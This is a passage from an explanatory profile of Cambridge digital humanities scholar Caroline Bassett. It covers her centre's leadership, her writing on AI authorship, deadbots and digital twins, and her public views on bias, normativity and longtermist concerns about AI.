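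Builders can reply, with good reason, that making something can change what a scholar thinks. Ruth Ahnert offers evidence for this in *Reflections on Collaboration in Living with Machines* (2026), though she does not mention Bassett or the quarrel. From 2018 to 2023 she worked with historians, computer scientists, curators and software engineers on a study of industrialisation in nineteenth-century Britain. She found that the most interesting work happened where their skills met, for example when handling the data exposed a mistaken assumption and made them rethink the historical problem. She also argues that preparing data and writing software are intellectual work and that the people who do them should be credited as authors. If she is right, treating builders as support staff is as unfair as dismissing theorists as talkers was.

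Bassett's position leaves room for this, because she objects only to practice without criticism. CDH counts "computational humanities" as part of the field. Ryan Heuser, its Assistant Professor of Digital Humanities, uses computers to study rhythm in verse and the history of ideas. That is a study of culture, but it need not involve any criticism of computing. Bassett's slogan about "cultural study" therefore works better as a statement of priorities than as a definition. If she means the phrase in this wide sense, few digital humanists would disagree with her. If she means that the field must always examine the power behind its tools, some of her own centre's teaching would hardly qualify, such as a 2021 session on cleaning up messy data.

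### The present role

Bassett was still Director in July 2026, when she spoke at an online event for Cambridge alumni with Heuser and the doctoral students Emmanuel Iduma, Yvonne Wang and Juan Pablo Angarita Bernal. The University of Cambridge's *Digital Humanities* (2026) still lists the same chair and college fellowship for her.

In the autumn of 2025 the centre was recruiting an associate professor or professor to start in January 2026 or soon afterwards, with Bassett as the contact for enquiries. The person appointed would immediately become Deputy Director, a role that rotates among staff, and might run the centre while the director was on research leave, according to the University of Cambridge's *Associate Professor/Professor in Cambridge Digital Humanities*.

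By November 2026 Ahnert was signing herself Professor of Digital Humanities and Deputy Director of CDH. She had taken all her degrees at Cambridge and joined Queen Mary University of London in 2010, according to the university's *Professor Ruth Ahnert*. Her title and the timing suggest that she got the job advertised in 2025. Bassett is therefore no longer Cambridge's only Professor of Digital Humanities. Ahnert's arrival does not suggest that Bassett has stepped down as director, since Ahnert is the deputy. Any time she spent in charge during Bassett's research leave would be temporary under the terms of the post.

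## Writing and public views on artificial intelligence

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. It writes by repeatedly predicting which short piece of text is likely to come next.

Bassett worked with large language models when they were still fairly obscure. In *Full Stack Feminism and the Digital Humanities*, an undated episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she described a project that trained two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, to write fiction. The team included a computer scientist, a technologist and people from the humanities. They wanted to know what creativity is and what happens to authorship when a machine can write. Bassett expected some colleagues to doubt that the project was digital humanities.

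Her centre had a project called Ghost Fictions, which may have been the same project or a related one. Cambridge Digital Humanities made a podcast about it in which Anne Alexander and Alan Blackwell discussed whether an algorithm could write a Jane Austen novel.

Bassett told Cambridge Alumni Magazine that an AI that wrote Shakespeare would be "deadly", and that she wanted instead to see what it might write that was "fundamentally not human". Such writing is hard to get from a system trained on human writing. A model can easily produce odd sentences, but readers still have to decide whether each one is a discovery or a mistake.

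### Editors and authors

Bassett's first essay on the subject, *The Construct Editor*, appeared in the journal *Textual Cultures* in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. It was about scholarly editors, who compare the surviving versions of a text, decide what to print and write explanatory notes. Bassett imagined handing more and more of that work to a language model. She thought editing tools were turning into editing agents, and that human editors would probably keep their jobs and work more closely with them. The "Jane" in the essay's subtitle, "Tweaking with Jane, Writing with Ted, Editing with an AI?", may well be Austen.

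The essay closed a special issue of short "provocations". Introducing the issue in *Provocations Toward Creative-Critical Editing*, Nabugodi and Ohge (2022) described the essay as a think-piece that questioned some basic premises of digital humanities. They also argued that even an editor who only wants to recover the author's final intention has to interpret the evidence, and that no set of rules removes the need for judgement. This suggests that editing is hard to automate, though it doesn't prove that a machine could never do it. Someone still has to answer for the choices, which fits Bassett's forecast of collaboration better than a forecast of replacement.

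Bassett moved from editors to authors in "The author, poor bastard: writing, creativity, AI", an eight-page chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of AI and Literature*. It appears near the front of the book, in a section on AI authors, just before David Gunkel's chapter "Does writing have a future?" The handbook came out in early 2025, according to King's College London's *New handbook explores the future of literature in the AI era* (2025), although Bassett's own bibliography dates the chapter to 2024. She later set it as optional reading for a group in Hong Kong, and it is probably the text she described to them as about the future of literature in an age of generative AI.

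### Generating literature or simulating it

That reading group met on 1 April 2026, the day before Bassett's public lecture at the University of Hong Kong, "The End of Literature? AI and the Future of Writing". In her abstract, published in the university's *Public Lecture & Reading Group* notice, she took for granted that LLMs can produce text. She mentioned fears of a "text-apocalypse" in which bots write to other bots and people automate their own writing. She asked whether a machine can generate literature "anew" or only simulate it, and whether "AI literature" exists as a kind of writing that scholars could classify and study. She also raised the possibility of a "post-literature" that would come after literature as people have known it.

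Bassett approached these questions by treating creativity as a process, which she calls "a new passage of forms". If creativity is spread over drafting, editing, publishing, reading and the replies of later writers, critics learn much less from asking whether a model's poem is better than a human one, or whether readers can tell them apart. Those tests make more sense if creativity lies in one moment of inspiration or one finished work, as people often assume. Critics who see it as a process would also have to ask where the model came in and what people did with its words afterwards.

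This approach suits the way many people already use LLMs, for a first draft or a revision, and avoids a stale argument about whether the machine is "really" creative. But it could make the question too easy, because almost anything can play some part in a long creative process, and nobody calls a dictionary or a walk an author. A reader who has finished a dull machine-written story may also reasonably feel that the process behind it doesn't matter.

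Bassett has found money to pursue the subject. Her centre advertised a three-year post, starting in spring 2026, to work with her and others on "AI and the future of creativity". The advertisement, the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, closed in September 2025. The projects would build better models of authorship, originality and "co-production", or work that people and machines make together. Applicants had to propose their own strand of the research but didn't necessarily need advanced technical skills. The university welcomed people from fields ranging from music to computer science.

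In June 2026 Bassett was one of three speakers at a Durham University event on how AI affects the way people understand themselves. The Institute for Medical Humanities' *Interdisciplinary AI* gives the title of her talk as "Where She Ended, She Had No Idea". One of the organisers' interests was the illusion of a character that people can get when they talk to an LLM, which Bassett had been writing about since her work on ELIZA.

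### Deadbots and digital twins

Some companies now sell imitations of people who have died. A deadbot is a chatbot or animated figure that imitates a dead person. A digital twin, in this trade, is a program that uses someone's records to predict what they would say, so it can answer questions after their death. In *Contagious Life*, an essay for the journal *Culture Machine*, Bassett (2025) tried to work out why these products are so unsettling.

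Bassett opens with a sales claim that "AI recreations offer a 96.5% similarity to the original person". Much of the industry talks as if only the quality of the copy mattered, which Bassett thinks is too narrow. She wants to know how the living and these programs affect each other, and she calls that contact "contagion".

Bassett starts with the "uncanny valley", an idea from the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori. He suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more human, but recoil when it is almost right. The valley is the dip in a graph of their liking. Mori advised designers to avoid it. "Nobody listened," Bassett writes, and "these days we live in the valley". She also notes that Mori's valley contained a corpse and a zombie as well as a puppet and an artificial hand, so the unease comes from life that seems too close to death as well as from lifelike machines.

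Bassett is careful about the word "we" here, because people tend to assume that disgust is natural and that the same things disgust everyone. She argues that those with the most power often decide what counts as disgusting and then call it natural. Mori later regretted putting the healthy human at the top of his diagram and the corpse at the bottom.

In the essay, Bassett disagrees on theory with Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computing. Fazi argues that computers work in separate steps while sensation is continuous, and that nothing bridges the two. She therefore looks for a kind of beauty or novelty that belongs to computation alone. Bassett accepts the gap but thinks people cross it all the time. Her best example is cinema, in which a series of still pictures moves only because of how human eyes and projectors work together. With a deadbot, she suggests, memory plays the part that the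 eye plays in film. People are used to thinking of someone as the same person after a long absence, and they can extend that habit to a program.

This is quite different from her remark to the alumni magazine about writing that is "fundamentally not human", when she was hoping for something new from the machine itself. By 2025 she was looking for it in the mixture of human and machine, where she also located creativity in the Hong Kong lecture.

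One of the essay's three cases is *The Employees*, Olga Ravn's novel about humans and artificial workers on a spaceship, in which the reader often can't tell which kind is speaking. Bassett likes its combination of the eerie and the dull. Between canteen meals and routine checks, the workers worry about what they are. She finds the same combination in companies' advertising for digital immortality.

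Another is Deep Nostalgia, a service from the genealogy company MyHeritage that animates old photographs. Bassett considered using a portrait of her great-uncle Noel, who died at the Somme at 22, but instead used a picture of an unknown ancestor, a cricketer, who gave her "a slow sardonic smile". Animating people whose lives she knew about seemed to her dishonest and "faintly coercive". She also suspects that movement destroys something in the original. Walter Benjamin, the German critic, wrote that viewers search an old photograph for a "tiny spark" of the moment it was taken. That spark may be harder to find once an algorithm has made the face smile.

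Her last case is the digital twin. It must say new things, or it would be only an archive, yet it must also stay true to the original, since few customers would pay for "an ancestor who changed their mind". Here Bassett briefly returns to Ricoeur, the philosopher she had used in her early work on identity and narrative. He distinguished between staying the same over time, as a person's character or habits may do, and being faithful to oneself, as people are when they keep a promise after their feelings have changed. A twin could plausibly stay the same, but it is much harder to see how it could be faithful in this sense, because a program that predicts what a dead woman would have promised is not bound by the promise.

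The cinema example only partly supports Bassett's argument. It explains why a deadbot can seem alive to a mourner, but she also suggests that the exchange might change both sides, and a film stays the same whoever watches it. Her partial answer is that a twin keeps building on new material and operating in the world, which makes it different from a film but doesn't make it alive. The essay is almost entirely about texts, images and advertisements. It includes no interviews with bereaved people who have used these services, so it doesn't establish whether they find them disturbing, comforting or silly.

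### Bias, sameness and cost

Bassett is usually more direct when she talks to the public about AI. In *Automation Anxiety*, a 2024 interview for Cambridge alumni in America, she said that people are "dazzled by the new" and put off questions about discrimination and justice until it is too late. She said that AI's effects depend on what people do with it and that the point isn't "whether AI is good or evil".

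Bassett nevertheless rejects the familiar view that technology is a neutral tool. On The Good Robot, she said that people who call AI a tool tend to assume that politics enters only when someone uses it. She thinks politics is already present in how companies make it. She therefore wants feminists to examine data, code and infrastructure, not only "polite" subjects such as how many women a company employs. The two statements are compatible if a technology can favour some outcomes without making them certain.

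Bassett told Academia Europaea in September 2025 that it is obvious why language models are biased about gender, since "they learn from us". She mentioned image systems that depicted doctors as male and nurses as female. She had earlier told the alumni magazine that a model trained on the internet learns from a subset of the people who speak English, and asked why anyone would expect the results to be neutral.

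Bassett also said that LLMs are "highly normative" and tend to "narrow discourse and reproduce the canonical", so that dominant ideas will probably grow stronger and opposing ones weaker. She was already thinking along similar lines the previous year, when the host of AI and You's *Guest Caroline Bassett, Digital Humanities Professor, Part 1* (November 2024) credited her with showing him how "technocratic rationality", a habit of mind that AI speeds up, reduces the novelty people meet in the world.

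The claim has several parts, and they need different evidence. A system that predicts likely text would plausibly favour common phrases and opinions, and researchers can check this by putting the same open question to models and to people and comparing how varied the answers are. Testing whether people who write with an LLM start to resemble one another requires comparing writers who use one with writers who don't. The political part is the hardest to test, because students could write more similar essays without any change in which ideas are influential, and a campaigner with little money might use the same model to reach many more readers.

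Bassett says that models are so normative partly because they are "pure discourse", with no bodies to ground their assumptions. This is weaker than her other reasons, since a library has no body either and can hold any number of dissenting books. The pull towards the average in how models choose their words explains the narrowing better.

She doesn't think the narrowing is inevitable, though she says the direction of funding favors it. She also says artists, teachers, activists and students already use AI tools in other ways, without naming any of them. Her own fiction project is one example. Someone who trains a model on unusual material and keeps the strangest results will get something quite different from an office worker who accepts the first draft.

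In the same interview, Bassett called the environmental harm from these technologies "urgent". She gave no figures and didn't say which uses might justify it. She also raises the issue in "Contagious Life", where she criticizes the sellers of digital immortality for promising to extend a life without limit when the computers required depend on limited energy and materials.

### "Future people" and present harm

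Bassett's complaint that calls to protect "future people" distract from present harm rests on the argument about history that she made when discussing *Furious*. She told Academia Europaea that such calls come from "short-termism", because people who think their own technology is exceptional care only about the present moment and the future it might lead to. She says that their refusal to learn from the past leaves them "trapped in the present".

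Bassett didn't say whom she had in mind. The phrase is common among longtermists, who hold that the lives of people centuries from now matter just as much as lives today, and that protecting them should be a priority. A longtermist could accept everything Bassett says about exceptional technology and keep that belief, because it rests on a view about whose lives count and doesn't require thinking that history is irrelevant.

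The two concerns also need not compete, since some of the same measures would serve both. A rule that companies must let outsiders test a model before release could help to catch racial bias as well as more dangerous faults. The concerns also overlap in Bassett's worry about the environment, which evidently extends to some future people, since much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who haven't been born.

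Her criticism still has some force in practice. Money, researchers' time and politicians' attention are limited, so a government that spends them on remote dangers may have less left to help a woman whom an automated system has just rejected for a job. Bassett offered no evidence in the interview on whether this is happening.

The remark also does not show how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is. In January 2024 she lectured to Cambridge alumni in Boston on why people are anxious about digital change, including changes that seem to bring new risks. The summary of her first AI and You episode mentions ELIZA, the Luddites and how passively people accept new technology. The summary of the second, *Guest Caroline Bassett, Digital Humanities Professor, Part 2*, lists psychology, mass movements, science fiction and the role of the big Silicon Valley companies. The lecture announcement and the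 two summaries do not give her views on catastrophic risk, regulation or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.
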